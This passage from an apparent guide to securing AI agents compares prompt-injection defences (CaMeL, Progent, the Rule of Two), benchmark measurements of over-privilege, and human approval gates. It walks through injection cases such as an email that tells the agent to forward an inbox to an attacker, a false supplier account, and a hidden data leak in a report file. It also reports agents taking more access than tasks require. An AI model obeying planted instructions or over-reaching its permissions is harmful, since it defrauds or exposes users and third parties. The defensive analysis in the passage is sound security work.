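
The task then proceeds as follows:

1. The planner writes the whole program from the clerk's request and the descriptions of the tools. It has not seen the email, so the planted instruction cannot add a step that forwards emails.

2. The interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the first line. It fetches the email and attaches a tag that records its source and who is allowed to read it.

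3. For the second line, the interpreter gives the email to the quarantined reader, which has to return an order number and an amount in a fixed format. The planted text may trick the reader into returning the wrong amount, but the reader has no tools and can't forward anything. The interpreter tags both values as having come from the email.

4. The third line takes Northgate's account number from the company's supplier database. The interpreter tags the number with that source.

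5. Before making the payment, the interpreter checks it against a policy that the company has written. The policy might require the account number to come from the supplier database or the clerk, and any amount taken from an email to match the purchase order. The real account number passes. If the planted text has altered the amount, the interpreter blocks the payment or asks the clerk.

If the planner had instead written a program that took the account number from the invoice, the number's tag would have shown that it came from the email, and the policy would have stopped the payment. Willison's pattern has no such check. The tags also carry through calculations, so if the program adds a delivery charge from the email to a price from the database, the total has both tags.

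An email can also affect a payment without supplying any of its details. For example, a program might pay immediately if the email marks the invoice urgent and wait otherwise. In its strict mode, CaMeL treats everything inside such a branch as depending on the email.

CaMeL's protection is only as good as its policies, and someone has to write one for every tool that matters. If the policies are too strict, the clerk gets so many approval requests that approving them becomes a habit. CaMeL also can't protect the company if the supplier database already contains the criminal's account number, because the policy treats that database as trusted.

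CaMeL works poorly when the steps of a task depend on what an email says. A user might reasonably tell an agent to "do what Alice asks in her email", but the planner cannot write a program for that without reading the email.

### Progent's changing permissions

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that sits between an agent and its tools. The system compares every tool call with a policy, a list of rules about the tools and their arguments, and blocks any call that no rule allows. A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent gathers more information.

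In Shi and colleagues' example, the user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In the email, Alice asks for a summary of the user's recent messages to be posted to the user's account on the chat service Slack. The policy model therefore proposes adding three tools: one to read emails, one to look up the Slack account and one to post messages.

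An SMT solver, a program that works out whether a set of logical conditions can all be true, checks whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one forbade. The new policy would, so the change needs approval. Once the agent learns that the user's Slack name is "alice", the policy model proposes limiting posts to that account. This change only removes permissions, so Progent applies it automatically.

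One of the recent messages contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to `eve@evil.com`. If this fools the policy model, the model proposes adding the tool for sending emails, and the solver identifies the change as an expansion. Whoever approves expansions can refuse it. The agent's attempt to send the email then fails, but the agent can still post the summary.

Progent guarantees that the agent's permissions can't grow without approval, but it does not guarantee that the approval is correct. Both proposed expansions in the example came from text in an email, and the approver has to recognise that only one serves the user's request. A deployer can also configure Progent to refuse every expansion, which prevents the agent from completing Alice's tasks, or to approve every expansion, which removes the protection. Shi and colleagues report that only 6% of policy updates needed approval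 in their tests on AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks, so a person might have time to consider each of those updates.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) identifies other limits. Progent checks only tool calls, so it does not stop attacks on the agent's written answer. It also depends on correct and complete policies, and people make mistakes writing them. The paper also warns that hostile text could cause an update to relax the restrictions. The approval step addresses this unless the deployer has set it to accept everything.

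Progent is probably easier to add to an existing agent because it doesn't change the agent's internal design. CaMeL requires a new architecture, but it can distinguish two identical account numbers by their source, which a rule about arguments can't do. Both leave some unneeded privilege and lose some useful work, as the measurements in the next section show.

### The Agents Rule of Two

Meta proposed a simpler test for deployers in *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). It considers whether an agent can do three things in one session:

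- process untrusted input
- access sensitive systems or private data
- change something or communicate with the outside world.

An agent should have at most two of these three properties. If it needs all three, it should work under supervision, with a person or another reliable check validating what it does. An attacker who wants to steal data with a planted instruction usually needs an agent with all three, because the agent has to read the instruction, access the data and send it out.

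The invoice agent has all three properties, since it reads suppliers' emails, has access to the company's accounts and makes payments. The company could require a clerk's approval, or it could split the work between two sessions. One would read the emails and produce an order number and an amount. The other, with no access to the emails, would look up the supplier and pay. The split works only if a program checks the values that pass between the sessions. If the reading session writes a free-text note for the paying session, the note can include the planted instruction.

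The rule is easy to remember and needs no new software, but each property is a matter of degree. Saving a draft payment and sending €50,000 both count as changing something. Two of the properties can also be dangerous without the third. Willison objected that an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. For example, a planted instruction could make it delete a public website. The Rule of Two is therefore better at identifying agents that need supervision than at showing that the rest are safe.

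### What separation cannot stop

Narrowing an agent's permissions prevents some harm, but an agent can still do serious harm with the rights its job requires. The Australian Cyber Security Centre describes an agent that installs security updates and has broad permission to write files. A malicious employee asks it to apply an update and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to. Narrower permissions would have prevented this, since installing updates doesn't require access to the logs. In another of the Centre's examples, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible turns off security updates to avoid restarts. An agent that manages updates may need the right to postpone them, so the company can't simply remove that right.

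The same applies to the invoice agent. If a criminal persuades the purchasing department to approve a false supplier, the account number still comes from the supplier database and the amount still matches an order. CaMeL would allow the payment, and so would a Progent policy that permits payments to approved suppliers. A daily limit at the bank would reduce the loss but not prevent it.

Separation also can't correct a misunderstanding between the clerk and the agent. "Pay this week's invoices" might mean the invoices that arrived this week or those due this week. If the agent chooses the wrong meaning, it pays real suppliers the correct amounts from an account it is allowed to use. This can happen without any text from an attacker or any overly broad permission. The company finds out when it runs short of cash, or when a supplier whose invoice was due asks to be paid.

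## Measuring how much unneeded privilege remains

Researchers usually judge defences such as CaMeL and Progent by how often planted instructions succeed on a benchmark and how many ordinary tasks the agent still completes. A defence can do well on both measures and still allow a transfer or deletion that no task needed.

### What an attack success rate leaves out

A planted instruction succeeds only if the agent proposes the attacker's call and the defence then allows it:

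P(attack succeeds) = P(agent proposes the call) × P(defence allows the call once proposed)

Suppose an agent follows a planted instruction in 1 run out of 100, and its defence allows every call. The benchmark records an attack success rate of 1%, although the defence has blocked nothing. If a criminal then finds wording that fools the agent half the time, the success rate will rise to 50%.

When Sharma and colleagues tested their agent on AgentDojo, one of the standard attacks failed even without a defence, so a defence that allowed everything would have had a perfect score. They therefore reported no attack success rates. Instead they built Ajar, described in a September 2026 preprint, which tests a defence on calls that the agent never proposed.

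### The rent example

The landlord's notice in the previous section comes from an AgentDojo banking task. The notice raises the rent by 100, so the agent has to change standing order 7 from 1,100 to 1,200, while the planted instruction targets standing order 6, which pays for a Spotify subscription. Both changes use the tool `update_scheduled_transaction`, so a list of permitted tool names either allows both or prevents the agent from adjusting the rent.

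Ajar starts from AgentDojo's reference solution, which in this case has three calls: read the notice, list the standing orders, and update order 7. It replays the solution, stopping before each call to test various possible next calls and record which ones the defence would allow. Some are calls the task needs. Others use a tool the task doesn't need, such as a balance check, or use a needed tool with the wrong arguments, such as reading a different file. The rest are the calls that AgentDojo's planted instructions are meant to trigger.

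Ajar generated 3,551 different calls from AgentDojo's 97 tasks and presented many of them at several points in a task, for a total of 10,471 tests. Ajar never runs the agent, so the result does not depend on how easily a particular agent is fooled.

### Leakage and sufficiency

Ajar's main measure is over-privilege leakage, the share of unneeded calls that the defence allows, weighted by harm:

leakage = (total weight of the unneeded calls allowed) ÷ (total weight of all unneeded calls presented)

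The weight depends on whether someone can undo the call and whether it affects only the user. The table shows the four weights, each with an unneeded call the invoice agent might make and the decisions of two imaginary defences on that call.

| Kind of call | Example | Weight | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible, affects only the user | Read an unrelated file | 1 | Allows | Blocks |
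| Reversible, affects a third party | Change a supplier's standing order | 3 | Allows | Blocks |
| Irreversible, affects only the user | Permanently delete a company record | 9 | Blocks | Blocks |
| Irreversible, affects a third party or funds | Pay a stranger | 27 | Blocks | Allows |

The weights add up to 40, so defence A's leakage is 4/40, or 10%, and defence B's is 27/40, or 67.5%. Without the weights, A would look worse, because it allows two of the four calls and B allows only one.

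A defence can reach zero leakage by blocking every call, so Ajar also measures sufficiency, the share of needed calls that the defence allows, averaged across tasks.

The weights reflect a judgement about risk. Sharma and colleagues repeated the calculation with five other sets of weights, and the ranking of the defences stayed broadly similar. The ranking changed most when every call had the same weight.

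### Results for five defences

Sharma and colleagues tested five defences. CaMeL checks where each argument came from, and Progent updates its policy as the agent works. AC4A writes an access policy once from the user's request and the tool descriptions. Permission Assistant compares each proposed call with the user's request. In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions.

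All five use a language model to write the policy or judge the calls. The table shows the results with Claude Sonnet 5 in that role. Sufficiency covers 92 tasks, because AgentDojo counts the other five tasks as complete before the agent does anything.

| Defence | Leakage | Sufficiency | Attacks it would allow | Tasks completed without it | Tasks completed with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of needed tool names | 0.355 | 100% | 99 of 609 | | |
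| Claude Code's auto mode | 0.301 | Not measured | 74 of 581 | 92.4% | 89.0% |
| AC4A | 0.111 | 71.5% | 46 of 609 | 85.6% | 50.5% |
| Progent | 0.103 | 90.2% | 34 of 609 | 87.6% | 87.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.090 | 70.0% | 16 of 609 | 86.6% | 64.9% |
| Permission Assistant | 0.081 | 96.1% | 25 of 609 | 85.6% | 74.2% |
| Exact list of needed tools and arguments | 0.002 | 91% | 1 of 609 | | |

The first and last rows are reference points, because Sharma and colleagues wrote both lists from the known solutions, which a deployer wouldn't have for a new task. The exact list shows that a defence can allow most needed calls and almost nothing else. Permission Assistant allows slightly more of the needed calls, but its leakage is about 40 times as high.

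Progent and AC4A differ by less than 0.009 in leakage, but the agent completed 85 of the 97 tasks with Progent and 49 with AC4A, a gap of 37 percentage points. Only about two points of that gap existed before Sharma and colleagues switched on the defences. AC4A allowed every needed call in 47 of the 92 tasks, compared with 70 for Progent, and a single refusal can make a task fail.

Sufficiency doesn't reliably predict how many tasks an agent completes either. Permission Assistant allowed more of the needed calls than Progent, but it reduced the agent's task completion rate by 11 percentage points, while Progent did not reduce it. A refused call lowers sufficiency by the same amount wherever it occurs in a task, but an agent can work around some refusals more easily than others.

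CaMeL would allow the fewest attacks of the five, partly because it also blocks legitimate work. It refused 41% of the 1,432 calls that were legitimate for the tasks, including useful but inessential ones, compared with 9% for Permission Assistant. In the rent example, CaMeL blocked the correct change to 1,200, probably because the new amount depends on an untrusted notice. Progent and AC4A allowed the correct amount but also three wrong ones, including a rent of zero. Permission Assistant allowed only the correct amount.

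Progent's policy updates reduce unneeded privilege. When Sharma and colleagues froze its first policy, leakage rose from 0.103 to 0.160, while sufficiency barely changed. The table counts each call once, at the earliest point where Ajar presents it. If it counted every test, Progent's leakage would fall to 0.034, because its policy becomes stricter as a task proceeds.

A defence's results also depend on the model it uses. With the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, sufficiency fell for all four defences that could use it. AC4A's leakage improved slightly, to 0.090, but the agent completed only 39.2% of its tasks. A deployer that switches to a cheaper model should measure both leakage and task completion again.

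### How far to trust the figures

The four defences other than auto mode can't be ranked by leakage, because the differences between them are too small and their 95% confidence intervals overlap. A defence that relies on a language model can give different verdicts on identical input, and AC4A's leakage ranged from 0.096 to 0.136 over three runs. The gaps between these four defences and the two reference lists are much larger than this variation.

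Auto mode's higher leakage is also outside that range, but it warrants more caution. Sharma and colleagues could score only 3,150 of the 3,551 calls, because the agent did not always propose the call they wanted to test. They tested auto mode on banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, whereas people normally use it for coding. It is also designed to block actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment, so there is little reason for it to block a harmless read that a task doesn't need. Harmless reads don't explain the whole result, however, because auto mode would also have allowed 74 attacks. It reduced the share of tasks the agent completed by only 3.4 percentage points.

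AgentDojo's tasks are synthetic and often simpler than real work. According to *AgentDyn* (2026), only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan as it learns more. That favours defences that fix the permitted actions at the start. AgentDojo's own checks confirm 27% of Ajar's labels, and the rest depend on rules Sharma and colleagues wrote. A call that reaches the goal with an unexpected tool counts as unneeded, even if it is a sensible alternative. Sharma also co-wrote AC4A, but the results show no sign of favouritism, since AC4A lost the most tasks.

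### Comparing rights granted with rights used

A deployer without a set of solved tasks can still compare the permissions its agent holds with the ones it has used. Google Cloud's *Overview of role recommendations* describes a service that makes this comparison for an account over the last 90 days, then suggests a narrower role for a person to accept or reject. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation* describes a service that drafts a new policy from up to 90 days of activity logs.

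Published comparisons show that most granted permissions go unused. Microsoft (2023) reported that software accounts, such as those of apps and scripts, used less than 5% of their permissions. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) found that 2.4 million workers used 4% of their 3.6 billion permissions over 90 days. Both companies sell security software, and neither figure is specifically about AI agents. These percentages also give equal weight to permission to read a calendar and permission to move money. *Permissions on the Loose* (2026) instead estimated which permissions 789 real cloud applications needed, and found that 47.7% of the applications had excess permissions.

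For the invoice agent, the company already listed what each credential permits when it set the autonomy levels. It would now extract the agent's calls from the logs, with their arguments, and compare the two. After 90 days, the comparison might look like this:

| Right granted | Use in 90 days | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Pay any account up to €50,000 | 3,000 payments to 140 suppliers on file, none above €6,200 | Allow only accounts on file, up to €10,000 |
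| Read the whole accounts mailbox | Messages in the invoice folder | Allow only that folder |
| Change suppliers' bank details | None | Remove |
| Cancel a scheduled payment | None, but a supplier may withdraw an invoice | Grant for a single task when needed |

Comparing only tool names would miss the first and most dangerous gap, because the agent uses its payment tool every day. Default logs may not contain enough detail for a better comparison. According to Anthropic's *Monitoring*, the activity data that Claude Code exports includes each tool's name but omits its arguments unless someone turns on `OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS`. Even then, Claude Code shortens individual values over 512 characters. AWS's draft policies similarly contain placeholders where a person has to enter the particular files or databases. For the invoice agent, the bank's records can supply the missing account numbers and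 amounts.

The arguments should also show how much data each call returned. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) treats the amount of data as a separate level of least privilege. An agent that needs one account number has too much access if its search returns the whole supplier database, even if it called the right tool.

An unused right may still be necessary. Logs from February to April, for example, won't include work on the year-end accounts. Google Cloud uses machine learning to predict which unused permissions an account will need later, but the clerks can probably identify the rare tasks themselves. The company should start by removing the unused rights that could do the most harm, and test the narrower credentials on copies of its systems.

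A right that an agent has used may also be unnecessary, because agents often take more access than a task requires. *OverAct* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on requests involving private data, and all seven retrieved more than the request authorised. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave 11 models a choice between weaker and more powerful tools that could all do the job. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) reports that 6 of the 11 chose a tool with more privilege than necessary in over 30% of cases. If the company granted every right that appeared in the logs, it would permanently authorise this excess access. AWS's tool also reviews denied actions, so someone should check that its draft doesn't grant a right the agent was refused.

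*Aletheia* (2026) checks whether a coding agent needs a permission by removing it, running the task again in a sandbox and seeing whether the result still passes its tests. The company could do the same with past invoices. It could also label each tool with the privilege it carries. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, found that such labels reduced unnecessary use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant labels in the same format did not help. They recommend using the labels alongside enforced limits, not in place of them.

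A task sometimes has no single smallest set of permissions. In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) analysed the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish for their services, using tasks generated from those tables. About 30% to 33% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft 365 data, had at least two minimal sets of permissions, neither contained in the other. The share was 3.2% for Google's services. For example, an agent that has to read the description of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, can use either a permission that covers 286 operations in 10 services, some of which change data, or a read-only permission that covers 565 operations in 27 services. The read-only permission is the better choice if the company is more worried about damaged records, but the narrower one may be better if it is more worried about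 leaks and has backups the agent can't change.

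## Asking a person to approve the agent's actions

An agent has to keep some dangerous rights because its job requires them. The invoice agent must be able to pay people, so the company may want a person to approve its payments first. This approval gate is meant to stop actions that nobody can undo, that would do a lot of harm if wrong, or that the user never authorised. A program can detect a payment above €10,000, but often only a person knows whether the company meant to make it.

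The reviewer needs to know what the action will do, and needs time to think about it and the authority to refuse. Suppose the financial controller receives a request to pay €4,200 to a supplier, but the request doesn't show that the company paid this supplier at a different account last month. The controller may also have too little time to check. In an experiment described below, people who could see the relevant evidence took a median of 33 seconds per decision. At that speed, 2,000 requests would take more than 18 hours. Even with a "reject" button, the controller can lack the authority to refuse, because approving is easier if colleagues complain about every late payment and nobody ever questions an approval.

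### How often people approve

When an agent keeps asking for permission, people stop paying close attention to what they are approving, a problem called approval fatigue. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August it reported 97%. The company does not explain how it calculated either number, so the rise may not be a real trend.

Users are much more selective when Claude Code presents a plan for approval, and reject 39% of plans. They may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach, so this figure doesn't show how many dangerous plans they catch.

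Many users have also set Claude Code to ask for permission less often. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow a programming language such as Python, which is almost as broad because a Python program can delete files or send data. If these are percentages of all active users, as the total suggests, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that "always allow" choices reduce fatigue by silently widening what the agent may do. The 97% approval rate covers only the requests that still reach a person.

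Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but thinks such a high approval rate suggests many users click through reflexively. The rate alone is weak evidence of that. If 99% of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer's approval rate is only one percentage point lower than that of someone who approves everything without reading it.

To judge an approval gate, a deployer needs to know what share of the dangerous requests people approve, because the overall approval rate gives little information. In an experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. The assigned tasks required 11 of the actions, and the other seven went beyond them, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.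 The 34 people who had to decide on every action approved 94.1% of the required ones and 40.3% of the others, so they clearly distinguished between the two. If they had approved each kind at the same rate but only one action in every 100 had been unrequested, their overall approval rate would have been about 94%, close to the rate Anthropic reported in March.

### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic measured this share with 1,053 paid testers, whom it hired through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were in an evaluation but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

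The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 sessions, or 13.6%. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic also ran auto mode's classifier on the same commands. The classifier blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and the share it blocked did not fall as sessions got longer.

Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved and allowed 6 that a tester refused. The other figures in the table can be calculated by subtraction.

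| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The classifier alone missed 116 commands, or 11.0%. If the company had also required the tester's approval, 110 would still have got through, or 10.4%. Adding the classifier to the tester's approval has a much larger effect, cutting misses from 86.4% to 10.4%.

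The testers also refused only 5% of the commands that the classifier wrongly allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of its 116 misses instead of 6. Some commands were probably hard for both to recognise as dangerous.

This calculation combines two separate tests, because the testers did not review the classifier's decisions. People who know that a classifier has already checked a request may trust the classifier and review the request even less carefully, but they may review more carefully if they see only the few requests that the classifier flags as doubtful.

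### How far the result applies

With 1,053 testers, chance would move the 13.6% figure by only about two percentage points either way. The larger uncertainty is whether the testers behaved like people reviewing an agent at their own workplace. They were not working on their own code, and a developer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

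The decline during a session may be due to fatigue, but it may also have occurred because the people who reached 50 prompts were those who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic does not say whether it timed the dangerous command at random.

The comparison doesn't measure how often the classifier or the testers blocked actions that should have been allowed. Anthropic measured the classifier's false-positive rate separately, but without the same figure for the testers, nobody can say which made better decisions overall.

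Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default. Willison agreed that auto mode is better than constant approval requests, but pointed out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection.

### Why reviewers miss dangerous requests

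People caught far more unsafe requests in two smaller studies, Yan's and *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). In the second, 80 volunteers each made 12 approval decisions using one of four screens. The table includes the least and most informative screens.

| Study | Reviewers | Unsafe requests | Unsafe requests refused | Harmless requests approved |
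|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 per session | 13.6% | Not reported |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 people from outside the software industry | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 94.1% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 91.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues, summary of consequences | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 85.8% |

The studies used different people and requests, so their results are not directly comparable. In the two smaller studies, reviewing was the participants' only job and unsafe requests were common. Anthropic's testers had other work to do and encountered one dangerous command in a long series of ordinary ones, which is closer to how people supervise an agent. Hossain and colleagues expect habituation to become the main risk when violations are rare.

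People respond less to a prompt the more often they see it. This effect, called habituation, is well known from research on browser warnings and security dialogues, which *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) summarises. In a 2010 field experiment, Böhme and Köpsell found that people also tend to accept consent dialogues that look like ones they have seen before.

Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output, adds to the problem. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey explains it in terms of attention. A developer fixing a bug is concentrating on the bug when the agent asks to run a command. If the last 50 requests were harmless, approving this one without reading it will probably save time and do no damage, and each time that happens, the habit of approving requests unread gets stronger.

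According to Bengio and colleagues, researchers at Google DeepMind anticipate attacks designed to cause approval fatigue or to show reviewers a summary that looks harmless. For example, a planted email might lead the invoice agent to ask 60 trivial questions before it proposes the fraudulent payment.

However, people don't always approve unrequested actions through inattention. In Yan's study, 30 of the 34 people who reviewed every action approved an unrequested phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 7 approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Many probably thought the call was useful. A person can authorise something that the original request didn't mention, which is one reason to require a person's approval.

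### Asking less often

The human-oversight principle in the 2026 Singapore Consensus calls for matching oversight to risk and for structured human decisions at defined points in a task. According to Bengio and colleagues, oversight can include approving actions beforehand, monitoring the agent while it works, reviewing actions in batches, and using AI to assist the reviewer. They also cite IMDA's four triggers for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user.

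OpenAI's browsing agent Operator used a similar division. It asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required the user to watch while it worked on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Bengio and colleagues present this as an example of current practice, but the example does not show that reviewers caught more mistakes.

Since the invoice agent already saves drafts without asking, the company could reduce the number of requests by showing a clerk one list of proposed payments each day. A careless click would then approve the whole list, so the company should put unusual payments at the top and require a separate decision on each.

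Another way to ask less often is to let users set rules in advance. One group in Yan's study chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. They received an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than the people who decided on everything (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They had chosen "ask" for 81% of their rules, which postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. A company that knows its agent should never change a supplier's bank details should choose "never" rather than leave the decision to whoever is on duty.

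A system can also learn from past approvals. *Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that asks less often about the kinds of change a developer usually approves. In its evaluation, the system took an approval rate of at least 90% as a sign that the developer wanted fewer check-ins. At the rates Anthropic reports, the average Claude Code user would meet that threshold. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, warn against this inference because repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of a preference. A record of careful approvals is therefore better evidence for relaxing a gate than a record of quick ones. Hedwig keeps some checks regardless of the developer's record, and developers can withdraw trust they have given.

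### Plans and previews

Anthropic's data suggest that people engage more with a plan than with a single command, and developers also seem to prefer reviewing plans. In a survey of 21 experienced users of coding agents, Shukla and colleagues found that 11 wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and another 2 wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. They also cite a study of 48 people in which 81% preferred checkpoints during a task to a single confirmation at the end.

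Approving a plan is not enough if the agent can depart from it. The invoice agent's plan might be to read the new invoices, match them to orders and pay those that match. A clerk could reasonably approve this plan before the agent has opened the email with the false account number. The scaffold should therefore prevent the agent from departing from the plan, and require a new approval before any irreversible step whose details were unknown when the clerk approved the plan.

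The reviewer also needs to see what the step will do. Hossain and colleagues give an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice records into a file called `report.csv`, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, recipient and filename all look fine, but the request doesn't show that the file contains the data the user wanted to withhold.

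Their experiment compared four ways to present such a request. The first was a short description of the action, and the second added the exact arguments of the tool call. The third also showed the user's original restriction and a full log of what the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third but put the consequence in a single statement next to the decision buttons, with links to the supporting events. In this example, the statement was that the attachment came from the full invoice records.

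Participants approved 55.0% of unsafe requests with the first screen, 43.3% with the second, 32.5% with the third (the log) and 24.2% with the fourth (the summary). Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Changing from the log to the summary may have had no effect. After adjustment, the summary reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. When violations depended on several earlier steps, participants approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the summary. The median decision took 16 seconds with the short description and 33 with the summary.

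A misleading preview could be worse than none, because people may trust it. The summary should come from the scaffold's own record of events, since a compromised agent could describe its actions falsely. The scaffold should also execute exactly what the reviewer saw and request approval again if any argument changes. Even an independent record can be incomplete, as the monitor behind Hossain and colleagues' summaries detected 107 of 120 violations in their test.

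A person asked to approve a command cannot always tell from its text what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that asks to run `cargo build`, an ordinary command for building software. If the project contains a malicious component, the build can read the user's private login key and change the computer's settings, but the prompt would show only the build command.

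Zhong and colleagues let the agent work first and ask the user to review the result. Their file system, YoloFS, keeps the agent's changes separate from the original files until the user accepts them. In 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden side effects, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. In the other 3 it did not, but YoloFS still held the changes for the user's review. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it and needed less input from the user. YoloFS can't undo a completed payment or a leak, so actions that could cause either still need a decision beforehand.

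### Two reviewers and refusal by default

For actions that cannot be undone, the company can require two people to approve, though this helps less than it seems if both are inattentive. If each reviewer catches 13.6% of dangerous requests and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 1 − 0.864², or about 25%. Two reviewers who each catch 60%, roughly the rate in Yan's study, would together catch about 84%. The real gain is likely to be smaller, since each may assume that the other has checked. The second reviewer should therefore decide without seeing the first decision, and the company should fix a bad approval screen before paying for a second reviewer.

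The company also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. Refusal should be the default, because if the agent may proceed after an hour without a reply, an attacker only needs to send the false invoice at night. Similarly, in sessions with nobody to ask, the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code ends the process after three blocked actions in a row or 20 in total. Refusal can also do harm, for example if a payment misses its deadline, so an unanswered request should go to another reviewer before it becomes urgent.

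For the invoice agent, the gates might look like this. The combination is a proposal that nobody has tested.

| Action | What the reviewer sees | Who decides | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay known suppliers up to €1,000 each | One daily list, with mismatched orders and unusual amounts at the top | One clerk | The payments wait, and another clerk gets the list the next morning |
| Pay more than €1,000, or pay a new account | The clerk's original request, the invoice, the source of the account number, and the last payment to this supplier | Two people, separately | The agent doesn't pay, and a manager gets an alert before the due date |
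| Change a supplier's bank details | The old and new details, and the message that asked for the change | A clerk, who phones the supplier and makes the change personally | The old details stay |

Reviewers also need more options than yes and no. LangChain, which makes software for building agents, lets a person edit a proposed tool call as well as approve or reject it. Salerno and colleagues recommend distinguishing between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. If the controller refuses a payment because the invoice is fraudulent, the agent shouldn't try again with a smaller amount.

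The company can test its own approval gate the way Anthropic measured its testers. It would occasionally add a false payment request to the queue, make sure the bank could never execute it, and record whether the reviewer refused it. It should also count the legitimate payments that reviewers refuse, which Anthropic's comparison left out. Staff should know about these tests. If reviewers miss most of the false requests, the company shouldn't count their approval as a safeguard when it sets the agent's limits.

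In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The tester study doesn't contradict this, because it measured how people respond to one of many routine prompts, not how they handle a rare decision they know is important.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

EU law will require human oversight of agents that count as high-risk AI systems under the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. People must be able to oversee such a system effectively while it is in use. The provider must enable overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard, override or reverse that output. Overseers must also be able to bring the system to a halt in a safe state.

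Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces. The deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" have separately confirmed it. The law allows exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses of these systems. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, an annotated edition of *Article 14* gives the date as 2 August 2028. An agent that ranks job applicants could count as high-risk, but one that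 pays supplier invoices probably would not.

Article 14 also mentions automation bias and requires providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, describe the resulting division of responsibility between providers and deployers as asymmetric. A provider can warn a reviewer about automation bias, but the deployer usually decides how many requests the reviewer receives in a day and whether anyone objects when the reviewer refuses one. A warning is unlikely to help a reviewer who has already approved 50 harmless requests that morning and has 200 left.

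## Letting a classifier approve the agent's actions

A company whose reviewers approve almost everything could let software handle the routine approvals and keep its reviewers for the few decisions that need them. Fixed rules can do some of this, such as capping payments, but nobody can write a rule for every command an agent might propose. Some developers therefore use a second language model as a classifier to read each proposed action and allow or block it. The best documented example is Claude Code's auto mode.

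### How auto mode decides

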